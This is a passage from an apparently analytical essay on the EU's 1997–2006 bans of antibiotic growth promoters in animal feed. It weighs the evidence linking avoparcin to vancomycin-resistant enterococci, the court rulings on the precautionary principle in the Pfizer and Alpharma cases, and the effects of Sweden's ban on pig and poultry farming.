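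Farms probably mattered because of how much avoparcin they used. In 1994 Danish farmers used about 24,000 kg of it, while Danish doctors used 24 kg of vancomycin. Austria imported an average of 62,642 kg of avoparcin and 582 kg of vancomycin a year from 1992 to 1996. Weight is a crude measure, since Denmark had far more pigs and chickens than patients on vancomycin, and a dose given to a chicken is not equivalent to one given in intensive care. But with a ratio of a thousand to one, it is still hard to believe that Danish hospitals were the source of the VRE on Danish farms.

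These studies were not experiments. Farms that used avoparcin may also have been larger or more crowded, or have bought their animals from different suppliers. The four farms with VRE but no avoparcin show that the bacteria could arrive or persist without the drug, and the 1988 experiment on chicks had not reported a rise in avoparcin resistance. The known mechanism of cross-resistance between avoparcin and vancomycin made up for much of this weakness in the evidence. Aarestrup and Carstensen did run an experiment with tylosin. According to Marshall and Levy, it found that pigs' gut enterococci became resistant to the related human medicine erythromycin within a week.

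### Shared genes, different strains

Wegener and colleagues had several reasons to think VRE, or its genes, crossed from animals to people. Meat sold in Denmark often contained VRE. European studies, unlike American ones, often found VRE in healthy people. Volunteers who swallowed ten million cells of an animal strain carried it for at least three weeks.

One line of evidence used a small difference in the DNA of Tn1546, the transposon that carries the *vanA* genes. At one position, some copies have the base G and others have T. The difference has no known effect, so it can be used to trace where a copy came from. Danish researchers checked this position in 271 isolates and published the result in 1998, after the EU had banned avoparcin but before it voted to ban four more growth promoters.

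| Source | Isolates | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 193 | 193 | 0 |
| Pigs | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| People | 45 | 29 | 16 |

Poultry had only the G version and pigs almost only the T version, while people had both. If people had been infecting the animals, both versions should have turned up in both poultry and pigs. The pattern is what one would expect if people picked up G from chicken and T from pork. Consistent with this, every human isolate from one Muslim country, where people presumably ate little pork, had G.

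The argument is good evidence about the direction of spread, but it has weaknesses. Wegener and colleagues could not explain why pigs and poultry differed. If a few strains had spread widely through the poultry trade, the 193 poultry isolates would amount to far fewer independent observations. Farm animals and people might also both have acquired the bacteria from another source.

The variants can be used to trace only the genes. Evidence on whole bacteria gave less support to the Danish case. Wegener and colleagues compared 84 isolates of *E. faecium* from Danish pigs, chickens and people and concluded that all three shared a common pool. In 2000 Willems and colleagues used a finer method to sort 255 resistant isolates from several countries. As Webb and colleagues report, all the pig isolates fell into one group, along with 76 per cent of those from healthy people. Another group contained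 95 per cent of the poultry isolates and half of those from poultry farmers. But 84 per cent of the isolates from hospital epidemics in Britain, the United States and Australia formed a separate group.

So healthy Europeans very probably did carry bacteria from farm animals, especially pigs, but most patients in hospital epidemics carried other strains. For farm resistance to reach those patients, the *vanA* genes would usually have had to move from an animal strain to a hospital strain. This was possible, because Tn1546 moves readily between enterococci, and Wegener and colleagues cite unpublished work in which it did so inside a mammal's gut. Nobody knew how often it happened in people.

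### The Dutch nursing homes

If people got VRE from meat, vegetarians should carry less of it. Dutch researchers tested this by sampling the residents of two nursing homes, one of them vegetarian. *The Lancet* published the result in the spring of 1997. The Commission had removed avoparcin from its list a few months earlier, so the study could not have informed that decision, though it has often been cited as evidence since.

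None of the 42 vegetarians carried VRE, and six of the 62 meat eaters did. (Sharon Levy gives the meat eaters' rate as 20 per cent. Six of 62 is just under 10 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from counting only the 32 meat eaters whose samples contained any *E. faecium*.)

An exact test shows how much such numbers can bear. Suppose that diet made no difference, and that the six carriers were scattered at random among the 104 residents. The chance that all six would be meat eaters is

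(62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57) ÷ (104 × 103 × 102 × 101 × 100 × 99) = 0.041.

This probability, about 4 per cent, is just under the usual 5 per cent limit, which fits the "P<0.05" that Wegener and colleagues print beside the result. But it counts only outcomes in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test also counts outcomes at least as unlikely in the other direction, here those in which five or six of the six carriers are vegetarians. These have probabilities of 0.035 and 0.003, which bring the total to 0.079. The two-sided test also reproduces the 0.043 that Wegener and colleagues give for their pig herds, so by the test that fits their own data, the Dutch result narrowly misses significance.

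The difference between vegetarians and meat eaters is significant on a two-sided test if only residents whose samples contained *E. faecium* are counted. In that group, none of 23 vegetarians and six of 32 meat eaters carried VRE (p = 0.035). This comparison is defensible, since every VRE in the study was an *E. faecium*. But the finding is fragile, because its significance depends on the choice of denominator. Among all residents, a single vegetarian carrier would have raised the one-sided p-value from 0.04 to 0.14.

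The ranges of plausible rates are more informative than the tests. None of the 42 vegetarians carried VRE, but the true rate among such vegetarians could still be as high as 8 per cent. Six of the 62 meat eaters carried it, and the true rate among meat eaters could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent. Meat eaters may therefore have carried VRE many times as often as vegetarians, or hardly more often.

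A larger problem is that the test treats the 104 residents as independent, although they lived in only two buildings. Enterococci spread easily between old people who share staff and bathrooms. One resident back from hospital could have given VRE to five others, and the six carriers would then count as one event. Doctors at the two homes may also have prescribed different amounts of antibiotics. Surveying a few people in each of many homes might have solved these problems, but adding more residents from the same two homes would not have.

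The Dutch study therefore mildly supports the idea that people got VRE from meat, which is consistent with the gene variants and the findings in meat. It could not show that the meat came from animals fed avoparcin, and it provides no evidence about illness, since the carriers were not reported to be sick.

### American infections and European carriers

Europe used avoparcin and had few VRE infections, while the United States had never allowed it and had an epidemic. This was the most awkward fact for the case against the drug. By 1997, VRE caused more than 15 per cent of the enterococcal infections that patients caught in American hospitals. According to Webb and colleagues, VRE rose from little or nothing in 1989 to 25.9 per cent of enterococci from American patients' blood in 2000. European hospitals had only sporadic outbreaks, although many healthy Europeans carried the bacteria.

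A hospital epidemic could start without avoparcin, and a large reservoir of resistant bacteria in animals and healthy people was not enough to start one, so defenders of the drug could reasonably ask what harm it had done.

Wegener and colleagues answered that an epidemic needs both a source of VRE and heavy use of antibiotics that remove competing bacteria. American hospitals used far more vancomycin than European ones, and probably more of the cephalosporin antibiotics that also favour enterococci. Figures from Webb and colleagues support the claim about vancomycin. American use rose from 2,000 kg in 1984 to 11,460 kg in 1994, when France used 1,151 kg and Germany, Italy, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark each used between 24 and 408 kg. The gap is wide even after allowing for population.

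This is a convincing explanation of why Europe had been spared. But if hospital prescribing decides whether VRE becomes an epidemic, the animal reservoir was dangerous mainly because European hospitals might begin to prescribe like American ones. That was still a forecast, though a realistic one, since resistant staphylococci were pushing doctors towards vancomycin.

The rest of the Danish answer was weaker. Wegener and colleagues suggested that travellers, tourists and imported food had brought VRE to American hospitals, but gave no data on any of them. They also rejected the idea that American hospitals had more dangerous strains, because VRE infections on both continents involved so many types. A year later, Willems and colleagues found a separate group of epidemic strains, which suggests that Wegener and colleagues dismissed the idea too soon.

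Epidemiologists have a standard model for causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient, which Hoelzer, Wong and colleagues (2017) apply to resistance in *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks*. An outcome may need several component causes together, and different sets of causes may produce the same outcome. Travel and heavy prescribing might cause VRE infections in Chicago, while avoparcin and moderate prescribing cause them in Copenhagen. The American epidemic therefore does not rule out avoparcin as a cause elsewhere. But the model also makes the harm harder to quantify. If an infection required causes both on the farm and in the hospital, it is fully attributable to each, so there is no single answer to what share avoparcin caused.

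### Illness, and how much of it

People do fall ill with resistant bacteria from farms, and the best evidence concerned salmonella. Salmonella makes people sick directly, and investigators can follow a strain from farm to food to patient, so this evidence is much less uncertain than the evidence on enterococci. Consumer Reports' *The Overuse of Antibiotics in Food Animals Threatens Public Health* quotes an expert review from about 1989 that described salmonella from animals fed low doses of antibiotics spreading to people, "who thus acquire clinical salmonellosis". Ten years later the US National Research Council also found a demonstrable link between antibiotics in food animals, resistance in those animals and the spread of disease to people.

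Resistance can make such an illness worse in three ways, according to Hoelzer and colleagues. The first drug fails and effective treatment starts late, the doctor has to use a less suitable drug, or the resistance genes are linked to genes that make the bacterium more dangerous. These effects are hard to measure because patients with resistant infections are often older or sicker to begin with.

Measuring the total was even harder. In a 1995 chapter called *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry*, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had no doubt that a risk existed but called direct evidence of human illness or death "sparse and difficult to obtain". An earlier committee had estimated how many Americans died of resistant salmonella from farms. The office wrote that if this estimate was roughly right, it was probably impossible to determine what share of the 40,000 salmonella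 cases reported each year was due to farm antibiotics.

American efforts to restrict antibiotics in feed had been stalled since the 1970s. The country's audit office, GAO (1977), complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still permitted low doses of several antibiotics in feed although nobody had established that they were safe. The FDA had announced in April 1977 that it would restrict penicillin and tetracyclines in feed. According to Sharon Levy, a congressional committee then asked for more data, and the agency took the proposal no further. The FDA had Stuart Levy's experiment, and better evidence on salmonella than Sweden had on its own additives, but it could not say how many people had been harmed.

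Little of the evidence on illness concerned the drugs the EU banned. The salmonella findings were mainly about penicillin and tetracyclines, which European farmers could no longer use for growth, and about sick or at-risk animals. For avoparcin, Wegener and colleagues cite no patient whose infection investigators had traced to a treated animal, though they had every reason to cite one.

Virginiamycin could hardly have caused a patient's treatment to fail by December 1998, when the EU voted, because the related human medicine, quinupristin/dalfopristin, was only about to reach the market. Researchers had already found *E. faecium* resistant to quinupristin/dalfopristin in poultry in the United States, the Netherlands and Denmark, and the same resistance gene in animals and people. Avilamycin raised the same worry about a drug still in development, and 69 per cent of the *E. faecium* isolates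 from Danish poultry were resistant to avilamycin. The feared harm was that new medicines would fail patients, so if regulators had waited for causal proof, the medicines would already have been failing.

Official language was firmer by 2003, when a joint workshop of the World Health Organization, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the international animal health body found "clear evidence of adverse human health consequences" from the use of antibiotics outside human medicine. That use includes treating and preventing disease in animals as well as promoting growth. At the time, the EU was deciding whether to ban the growth promoters with the weakest case against them. Marshall and Levy list two of these, monensin and salinomycin, as having no use in human medicine and no demonstrated cross-resistance to a human medicine, so there was no known way for resistance to them to make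 a human treatment fail.

In 1997 there was good evidence that avoparcin favoured VRE in animals and that healthy people picked up the bacteria. But the step from a healthy carrier to a sick patient rested on gene transfers that researchers had seen in the laboratory and never counted in people. It was therefore unproved that the drug harmed patients at all, as well as how much. Defenders of the bans often say that the mechanism was known and only the size of the harm was not. Hoelzer and colleagues, who worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, and wanted tighter restrictions, largely took this view in 2017. They found compelling evidence for every step from farm use to human illness but could not put a figure on the total harm. Their view is fair for farm antibiotics as a whole, but a little generous for avoparcin in 1997.

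## How the EU acted under scientific uncertainty

When two drug companies challenged the bans in court, both they and the EU's institutions accepted that science had not yet proved that the risk was real or shown how serious it was. They disagreed about what governments may do under such uncertainty. The judges ruled on that question in September 2002, and their answer became one of the leading statements of the precautionary principle in EU law.

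### Sweden's deadline

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, its ban on growth-promoting antibiotics conflicted with EU law. The terms of accession let Sweden keep the ban until 31 December 1998. According to the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), Sweden had to request a change in the law by then, with detailed scientific reasons, and the EU had to rule on the request by the same date. If the EU refused, Sweden would have to allow the additives again. The EU therefore had to decide by the end of 1998 even if the research was unfinished.

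Edqvist's commission assembled the Swedish case. A working group had called the impact negligible in 1977, but in 1997 the commission called the risk of increased resistance "far from negligible". Swedish scientists were more guarded about individual drugs. In its February 1998 report to Brussels, Sweden conceded that information on bacitracin was "too scarce" to assess the possible risks to human and animal health. It asked the EU to remove bacitracin anyway. Sweden objected to all use of antibiotics for growth, but EU law dealt with additives one at a time.

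Other governments used a safeguard clause in the 1970 directive. It allowed a member state to suspend an additive on its own territory if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, gave it detailed grounds to consider the additive dangerous. The Commission then had to examine those grounds quickly and decide whether to change the law for all member states. Denmark used the clause against avoparcin in 1995 and Germany in 1996, mainly because of the VRE findings.

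The Commission's avoparcin ban of January 1997 was formally an interim measure, which the Commission had to review by the end of 1998 in the light of new research. According to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998), the Commission had received no new information and so saw no reason to review the ban. It had also refused to renew the authorisation of ardacin, a drug of the same class, until the research on avoparcin was complete. The lack of evidence that had helped avoparcin's manufacturer while the drug was legal kept it off the market after the ban.

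### Denmark, virginiamycin and SCAN

In January 1998 Denmark used the safeguard clause again, against virginiamycin. The Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002) sets out the Danish Veterinary Laboratory's reasoning. Virginiamycin in feed favoured resistant *Enterococcus faecium*, and these bacteria also resisted related human medicines. Some of the animal bacteria carried the resistance gene *satA*, which researchers had also found in bacteria infecting hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, and could not rule out that the gene would then move into bacteria that normally live in people.

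The laboratory also said there was no serious threat to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, the human medicines at issue. Denmark wanted to protect drugs that its hospitals might need later if vancomycin stopped working. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, replied that knowledge about the transfer of resistance from animals to people was absent or inadequate, and that new patient data contradicted the Danish hypothesis.

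The Commission referred the question to SCAN, its scientific committee on animal nutrition. SCAN had already rejected a similar case from Finland, which had banned tylosin and spiramycin from the start of 1998. In its opinion of 5 February, it found too little evidence of a significant risk and no reason for a ban. But the committee thought resistance genes were more likely to reach people as resistant bacteria became more common in animals. It described this risk as "neither proven nor disproved" and added that someone might be expected to demonstrate it.

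SCAN's opinion on virginiamycin, of 10 July 1998, was also unfavourable to a ban. It gave these reasons:

- Denmark had supplied no new evidence that streptogramin resistance passed from animal bacteria to those living in the human gut.
- Danish surveillance had not found a single case of VRE (presumably among patients, since Danish livestock carried plenty), and resistant staphylococci were rarer there than almost anywhere in Europe or North America.
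- The avoparcin ban would probably help to preserve vancomycin and so postpone any need for streptogramins.
- In France and the United States, where farmers and doctors both used drugs of this class, growth promotion had not harmed their medical use.

The committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general worry about a reservoir of resistance genes in animals, but held that nobody could fully assess the risk without measuring how much resistance came from livestock. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur while researchers did this, and expected surveillance to reveal any significant rise in resistance.

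This was a reasonable case for waiting, but it assumed that a ban would still work if surveillance detected a problem. That was uncertain, because resistance had faded on Levy's farm after the drug was withdrawn, while resistance to nourseothricin had persisted in East Germany. SCAN's conclusion was also about Denmark, which had unusually few resistant hospital infections. The Commission had to decide for fifteen countries, and SCAN itself was concerned about such infections in southern Europe.

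The Commission drew much of its evidence for a ban from SCAN's own findings. All the virginiamycin-resistant enterococci and staphylococci from pigs and poultry were also resistant to the related human medicines. Resistant *E. faecium* had been found in 22 per cent of food from pigs and 54 per cent of food from poultry. A Dutch farmer and his birds carried strains with the same genetic fingerprint. The Commission accepted that this single case could not support a general conclusion, but took it as a sign that others might follow.

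### The rat study

About a week after the scientific panel SCAN gave its opinion, Denmark's representative told the EU's Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, a body of government representatives, about a new experiment. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown that a plasmid could carry *satA* from one strain of *E. faecium* to another in the guts of live rats. Earlier experiments had shown such transfer only in laboratory dishes.

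The Council called this rat study "major fresh evidence". SCAN discussed it in November and recorded that it brought no new information. SCAN's description is hard to defend, because the study was the first to show the transfer of this gene in a living gut, and SCAN had complained of a lack of new evidence on transfer. The Council's description is also hard to defend, because the two strains were isogenic (genetically almost identical) and the experiment could not show how often an animal strain passes the gene to a human strain in a person. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), a legal commentary on the two judgments, describes the study as evidence of transfer from animals to human beings, but an experiment on rats cannot show that.

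### Four drugs banned and four spared

In November 1998 the Commission proposed to ban virginiamycin, tylosin, spiramycin and bacitracin. *Antibiotic growth promoters set to be banned* (Clarke, 1998) reported that the Commission was acting before scientific investigations were finished, despite recent assurances that it would judge each product on scientific grounds. The Commission's Scientific Steering Committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance, which was due to report in mid-1999, six months after Sweden's deadline.

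The four drugs made up about 80 per cent of the market, according to Farmers Weekly's *Four antibiotics seem set to be banned soon* (1998). On 2 December ten governments in the Standing Committee supported the ban. Belgium, where Pfizer made its virginiamycin, voted against, as did Spain and Portugal. France and Italy abstained. The vote fell short of the required majority, so the proposal went to the Council of member states' ministers, which adopted it on 17 December as Regulation 2821/98. It took effect on 1 January 1999, but countries that had not yet banned the drugs could allow them until the end of June.

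The regulation went beyond the evidence on each drug and relied on a general rule that farmers should not use an antibiotic for growth if doctors also used it, or if it was known to cause cross-resistance to a human medicine. The Swann committee had recommended a similar rule in 1969, and a World Health Organization meeting had endorsed the same approach in 1997. The Council added that no new classes of antibiotic were close to approval, so the existing ones had to stay effective.

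The Council allowed monensin, salinomycin and flavophospholipol because neither doctors nor veterinarians used related drugs as medicines and no cross-resistance was known. It allowed avilamycin provisionally and asked the manufacturer for further studies. A related human medicine, everninomycin, was still in development. The Council thus protected the new streptogramin medicine, which was about to reach the market, but did not yet protect everninomycin, which was further from it.

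Sweden got only part of what it wanted. The EU adopted a rule similar to Britain's 1969 rule instead of Sweden's 1985 rule, and from January 1999 it formally required Sweden to apply EU feed law in full.

### The court's test

Pfizer sued in January 1999. Alpharma, the largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, sued in March. Both also asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban until it ruled. Its president refused in June because, according to the heading of the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. On 11 September 2002 the court dismissed both cases.

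The two judgments use almost the same test, which comes down to five requirements:

1. The risk must have a scientific basis. An authority does not need conclusive proof that the risk is real, or how serious the harm would be. But it may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The risk must appear "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" at the time.
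2. Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. Their advice has to meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If the data are too thin for a full assessment, the authority may still act, at very short notice if necessary.
3. An authority that departs from its scientific advisers must explain why. According to Segnana, the explanation has to be at least as sound scientifically as the advice it rejects.
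4. The institutions with political responsibility decide how much risk society should accept. They may consider how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it would last, whether anyone could reverse it and whether it might appear only after a delay. They may not demand zero risk.
5. The measure must be proportionate. It has to be suitable and necessary for its aim, it must be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim.

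The first requirement depends on the distinction between a hazard, which is anything capable of doing harm, and risk, which depends on the probability that it will. Showing that virginiamycin could in principle give rise to dangerous bacteria would establish a hazard. To justify a ban, the Council also needed evidence that harm was likely and serious enough to exceed what it considered acceptable, though it did not have to quantify the probability.

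The test is less strict in practice than its wording suggests, because the court gave the institutions wide discretion. It would not replace their assessment of complex facts with its own, and would intervene only if they had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. It would strike down the measure as disproportionate only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

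### Pfizer's arguments

Pfizer accepted that the EU could act before harm occurred, but argued that the authorities had to show that harm was probable and that society should tolerate very small risks in return for real benefits. It said that companies could not prove the absence of all risk, and that requiring them to do so would soon stop innovation. The court agreed that zero risk was the wrong standard, since nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm. It added that a purely hypothetical approach to risk was especially unsuitable for products that regulators had already examined and approved. But it rejected the argument that the authorities had to show probable harm. They had to show a thorough assessment and an objective scientific basis for finding a risk, without having to prove that the risk was real.

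Pfizer also challenged the EU ban on procedural grounds. Denmark had banned virginiamycin in January 1998 but completed its scientific file only on 1 April, so Pfizer argued that the Danish ban was unlawful and that the EU ban was therefore invalid too. The judges replied that the EU had to make its own assessment, which would be valid even if Denmark's had been defective.

SCAN's opinion was harder for the Council to set aside. Pfizer conceded that the opinion did not bind the Council, but two industry federations on Pfizer's side argued that it did, and accused the institutions of following media fears and Sweden's deadline. At the hearing, the Council's representatives argued that nothing SCAN wrote could influence the Council's position. The court held that the Council could disagree with SCAN, but only if it gave scientific reasons of its own, and found that the Council had drawn mainly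 on SCAN's analysis. In effect, the Council had accepted most of SCAN's facts but disagreed about whether to wait before acting.

Pfizer also argued that even if resistance did spread, it would do little damage. Segnana summarises the exchange:

| Pfizer's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Danish doctors were treating these infections successfully | The EU had to consider all its members, and resistance was appearing worldwide |
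| New antibiotics could deal with any resistance to streptogramins | Doctors need a choice of drugs, so the EU could preserve as many as possible |
| The bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems | Protecting such patients is a legitimate aim |
| The studies were inconclusive, so the EU should have waited for more research | Waiting for the harm would defeat the purpose of precaution |

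The first and last answers depend on the court's view that resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". If that is right, SCAN's plan to watch and wait was dangerous, because surveillance would detect resistance only when it was too late to reverse. The plan was much safer if resistance usually falls after farmers stop using a drug. The judges treated irreversibility as more certain than the evidence available in 1998 justified.

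### How lenient was the review?

Bacitracin was the harder case because the EU banned it without any opinion on it from SCAN. According to the Council, the Commission had asked SCAN about the Swedish request, but it had declined to give an opinion. Sweden's own report had found the data too scarce. Alpharma learned of the proposal through a trade federation on 5 November 1998, and ministers adopted the ban six weeks later.

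Some evidence linked bacitracin to resistance. Resistant *E. faecium* was more common in chickens that had received bacitracin than in others, which fits the 1988 experiment on chicks. Doctors used bacitracin mainly on skin and mucous membranes, and some publications suggested that it might help against vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE). The two sides disputed how important bacitracin was to medicine.

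The court upheld the ban by considering the drugs as a group. According to the court's summary, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the EU already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class to exclude every product with a use in human medicine. But the grouping was not chemical, since bacitracin is neither a macrolide nor a streptogramin. Although evidence about macrolides can show that resistance in general moves from animals to people, it cannot show how readily bacitracin resistance does so, or whether patients would suffer if it did.

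The court also excused the lack of a proper scientific opinion on the rat study. It held that SCAN's brief dismissal of the study did not count as one, because the committee had given no reasons, and that discussion among government representatives could not replace one. An authority could do without an opinion only in exceptional circumstances, but the judges found that these existed because the institutions already knew enough to take the study into account. They excused the lack of an opinion on bacitracin as well.

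Segnana notes this leniency but thinks the approach correct. In his view, scientists should not decide which uncertain risks a society accepts. He quotes the judges: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." That is a good argument for letting elected governments set the acceptable level of risk, but not for excusing them from getting expert advice, which the court itself had called an important safeguard against arbitrary measures. If institutions may skip the advice whenever they already know enough, a court has to check carefully that they did know enough, but the judges looked only for manifest errors.

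The virginiamycin ban meets the test reasonably well. A scientific committee had examined the drug in detail, cross-resistance had been established, and the Council explained why it disagreed with the committee. The bacitracin ban meets the test only because the court accepted evidence about other drugs in place of evidence about bacitracin.

### Temporary measures and the Commission's guidance

In February 2000, between the ban and the judgments, the Commission published guidance on the precautionary principle. It separates the decision whether to act from the decision what to do. The first depends on signs of a potentially dangerous effect that scientists cannot yet assess with enough certainty. For the second, the guidance asks authorities to:

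- keep measures proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen
- treat comparable situations alike, and stay consistent with measures they have already taken
- examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- review measures as scientific knowledge develops
- be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence

Both companies cited the guidance against the Council. The court ruled that the guidance could not bind a decision the Council had made more than a year earlier, but it treated parts of the document as a fair account of the law in 1998.

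Regulation 2821/98 required the Commission to re-examine the four bans by the end of 2000, using new research on resistance and a surveillance programme that the drugs' suppliers were to help run. It listed the kinds of evidence to consider but not what findings would lift a ban. This put the companies in a difficult position, because the court accepted that nobody could prove a zero risk. None of the four drugs returned. A temporary measure can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, unless the law sets a standard for ending it or makes it expire if nobody renews it.

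### The last growth promoters

Regulation 1831/2003, which set up a general system for authorising feed additives, ended the growth-promoting use of the four antibiotics still authorised for that purpose after the 1998 bans. Farmers had more than two years to adjust.

The evidence against monensin, salinomycin, flavophospholipol and avilamycin was weaker than the evidence against avoparcin or virginiamycin. In May 1999 a British minister told Parliament that the government was satisfied that none of the four was related to any antibiotic then used to treat people or animals (Hansard 1999). That year the Scientific Steering Committee recommended phasing out growth promoters from classes that medicine used or might use, which did not clearly cover the first three. The case against avilamycin had, if anything, weakened, because the company developing the related drug everninomycin abandoned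 it in 2000.

The regulation's exemption for coccidiostats makes it even harder to explain the ban on medical grounds alone. Farmers could keep giving poultry monensin and salinomycin to control parasites, and bacteria in a chicken's gut are exposed to the same drug whatever the reason for its use. If resistance to these compounds had been the main worry, the exemption would have left much of the danger in place.

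Two arguments still supported the wider ban. The first was that a drug with no medical relatives might acquire some later. Virginiamycin had been purely a growth promoter for more than thirty years, and its class became important in medicine only as other drugs began to fail. Monensin and salinomycin, however, are toxic enough to make this unlikely for them. The second argument was that an additive might preserve resistance to an unrelated medicine through linked genes. For these drugs, both arguments were more conjectural than anything the court had considered in 2002.

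The difference in treatment makes more sense as a judgement about benefits. Legislators accepted disease prevention, but not faster growth, as a good enough reason to give antibiotics to healthy chickens. Sweden had made nearly the same distinction in 1985. By 2003 legislators also had years of evidence from Swedish and Danish farms that had stopped using growth promoters. They therefore knew more about the drawbacks of a ban, though they had little new evidence against the last four drugs. A legislature may reasonably give up a small benefit to avoid a remote risk, but that is a different justification from the one the court examined. The bans of 1997 and 1998 are therefore much better precedents for acting on incomplete evidence of harm than the final ban of 2006.

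## What the bans cost and what replaced the growth promoters

When EU legislators voted in 2003 to ban the last growth promoters, Swedish farmers had managed without them for 17 years and Danish farmers for nearly four. Both countries had recorded piglet deaths, how many days pigs took to grow, and tonnes of drugs used, so the bans' effects on farms are better documented than the harm that legislators hoped to prevent. The average cost was small, but farms that raised newly weaned piglets bore most of it. Many growth promoters had also been preventing disease, and farmers who gave them up had to prevent it another way. For several years they often used the same drugs on prescription.

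### Swedish results by animal

The 1986 ban changed little for most Swedish livestock. The SOU report by Edqvist's commission, which relied here on a review by the veterinary scientist Martin Wierup, recorded no ill effects in calves, whose owners had mostly stopped using growth promoters already. Sweden had never authorised them for laying hens. Turkeys grew as fast as before and had no noticeable new health problems. Slaughter pigs had often received avoparcin or virginiamycin but showed no obvious clinical problems after the ban. A decade later, their production results were comparable to those in Denmark, where farmers still used growth promoters.

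Piglets did worse. They are prone to diarrhoea at weaning, when they lose the sow's milk, change feed and often meet unfamiliar animals. Olaquindox had controlled much of this diarrhoea. Robertsson and Lundeheim (1994) compared the averages of 220 piglet-producing herds in 1985 and 1986, and Wierup later followed the same herds to 1995.

| Measure | Change from 1985 to 1986 | Change from 1986–87 to 1994–95 |
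|---|---|---|
| Deaths after weaning | up about 1.5 percentage points | down 0.9 percentage points |
| Age at 25 kg | up 5–6 days | down 1–2 days |
| Efforts against diarrhoea (advice, prevention and treatment) | up fourfold | not given |
| Deaths before weaning | no significant change | not given |
| Piglets per sow per year | no significant change | not given |

By 1995, the pig herds had reversed roughly three-fifths of the increase in deaths but recovered at most two-fifths of the lost growing time. These fractions are approximate because the later comparison starts from a two-year average. The Swedish Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Fisheries told other governments in *Swedish experience of Banning the Use of Anti-microbial Growth Promoters* (2002) that farmers had largely solved the health problems in pigs and chickens within a few years. That was true of chickens, but it is hard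 to reconcile with the figures for pigs.

The herd figures have no control group, so although the rise in deaths was too large to be chance (p < 0.001), something other than the ban could have contributed to it in 1986. The recovery is also hard to interpret because better housing and breeding would probably have improved results over nine years even if farmers had kept using the drugs. Still, deaths rose in the one group of pigs that had depended most on growth promoters, at the age when they had depended on them, so the ban very probably caused most of the rise.

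Choices' later *Productivity impacts in Denmark and Sweden* (2003) also lists weaning a week later and 4.82 per cent fewer piglets per sow, whereas the Swedish herds had shown no significant fall in piglets per sow in the first year. Both findings could be right if farmers gradually responded to the diarrhoea by leaving piglets with the sow for longer. A sow's cycle from one litter to the next takes about 145 days, so another seven days would cut the number of piglets she produces each year by about 5 per cent.

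### The same drugs on prescription

Swedish chicken producers faced necrotic enteritis, a bowel disease caused by the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*. Growth promoters had almost eliminated it in the 1970s, but outbreaks became more frequent in the autumn of 1985, before the ban, and producers doubled the virginiamycin in feed from 10 to 20 mg per kg. When the ban came, they agreed with veterinarians and the feed industry on a transition period in which veterinarians would prescribe the drug at the same dose. According to the Swedish Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Fisheries, virtually all the country's chickens were still getting it in 1987.

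The industry used the time to find out what else prevented necrotic enteritis. Field trials without medicated feed linked the disease to poor ventilation and hygiene, careless management and feed too rich in protein. Feed companies cut the protein, raised the fibre and added enzymes, and producers who looked after their birds well received a bonus. In 1988 the industry stopped preventive treatment and instead gave sick flocks penicillin in their drinking water for two days. Antibiotic use against the disease fell from about 2,000 kg of virginiamycin in 1987 to 100 kg of penicillin in 1988. Greko reported in *Optimising use of antimicrobials for animals* that by the late 1990s farmers were medicating fewer than one chicken in 2,000 for the disease.

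The decline did not extend to all Swedish farming. National sales of virginiamycin rose from 1,088 kg in 1988 to about 2,400 kg in each of the next two years. Chickens were no longer getting it routinely, so most of it presumably went to pigs.

The same delay is clearer with olaquindox for piglets. The amount used per pig fell by 82 per cent between 1985 and 1987. Veterinarians then began to prescribe more, and in 1988 and 1989 total use was 5 to 6 per cent higher than in the last year before the ban. The commission estimated that farmers gave olaquindox to 12 per cent of weaned pigs in 1986, 76 per cent in 1989 and 12 per cent again in 1995. The prescribed dose was about three times the old growth-promoting dose, so these pigs must have received the drug for a much shorter time than piglets had before 1986.

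The law did not specify when a prescription was justified, and the Swedish Veterinary Association adopted guidelines only in 1990, four years after the ban. The guidelines required veterinarians to make a diagnosis, examine what had made the animals ill, and recommend improvements in hygiene along with the drug. Housing mattered at least as much. In a 1994 study of 55 piglet producers, herds that kept weaned pigs on deep straw bedding used a quarter to a third as much medicated feed as herds with conventional pens. But rebuilding old pens was expensive, and some farmers kept using antibiotics until they could afford it.

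Swedish sales of antibiotics for animals fell in two stages. They averaged 45 tonnes a year in 1980–84 and were down to 26 tonnes in 1986. They then rose to about 30 tonnes and stayed there until 1994, before falling to 20 tonnes in 1996 and, by Greko's figures, 16 tonnes in 2003. Sales excluding growth promoters had been about 31 tonnes in 1984, so for most of the first decade the ban removed growth promoters, but prescribed use was about as high, by weight, as before. The larger reduction in prescribing came later, with better housing and closer supervision.

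Good records made that supervision possible. Tetracycline sales nearly doubled between 1988 and 1993, from 4.7 to 8.8 tonnes, and no disease explained the increase. The Board of Agriculture traced almost all of it to one veterinarian's prescriptions for one herd. By 1996 sales had fallen to 2.7 tonnes.

### Zinc oxide and ionophores

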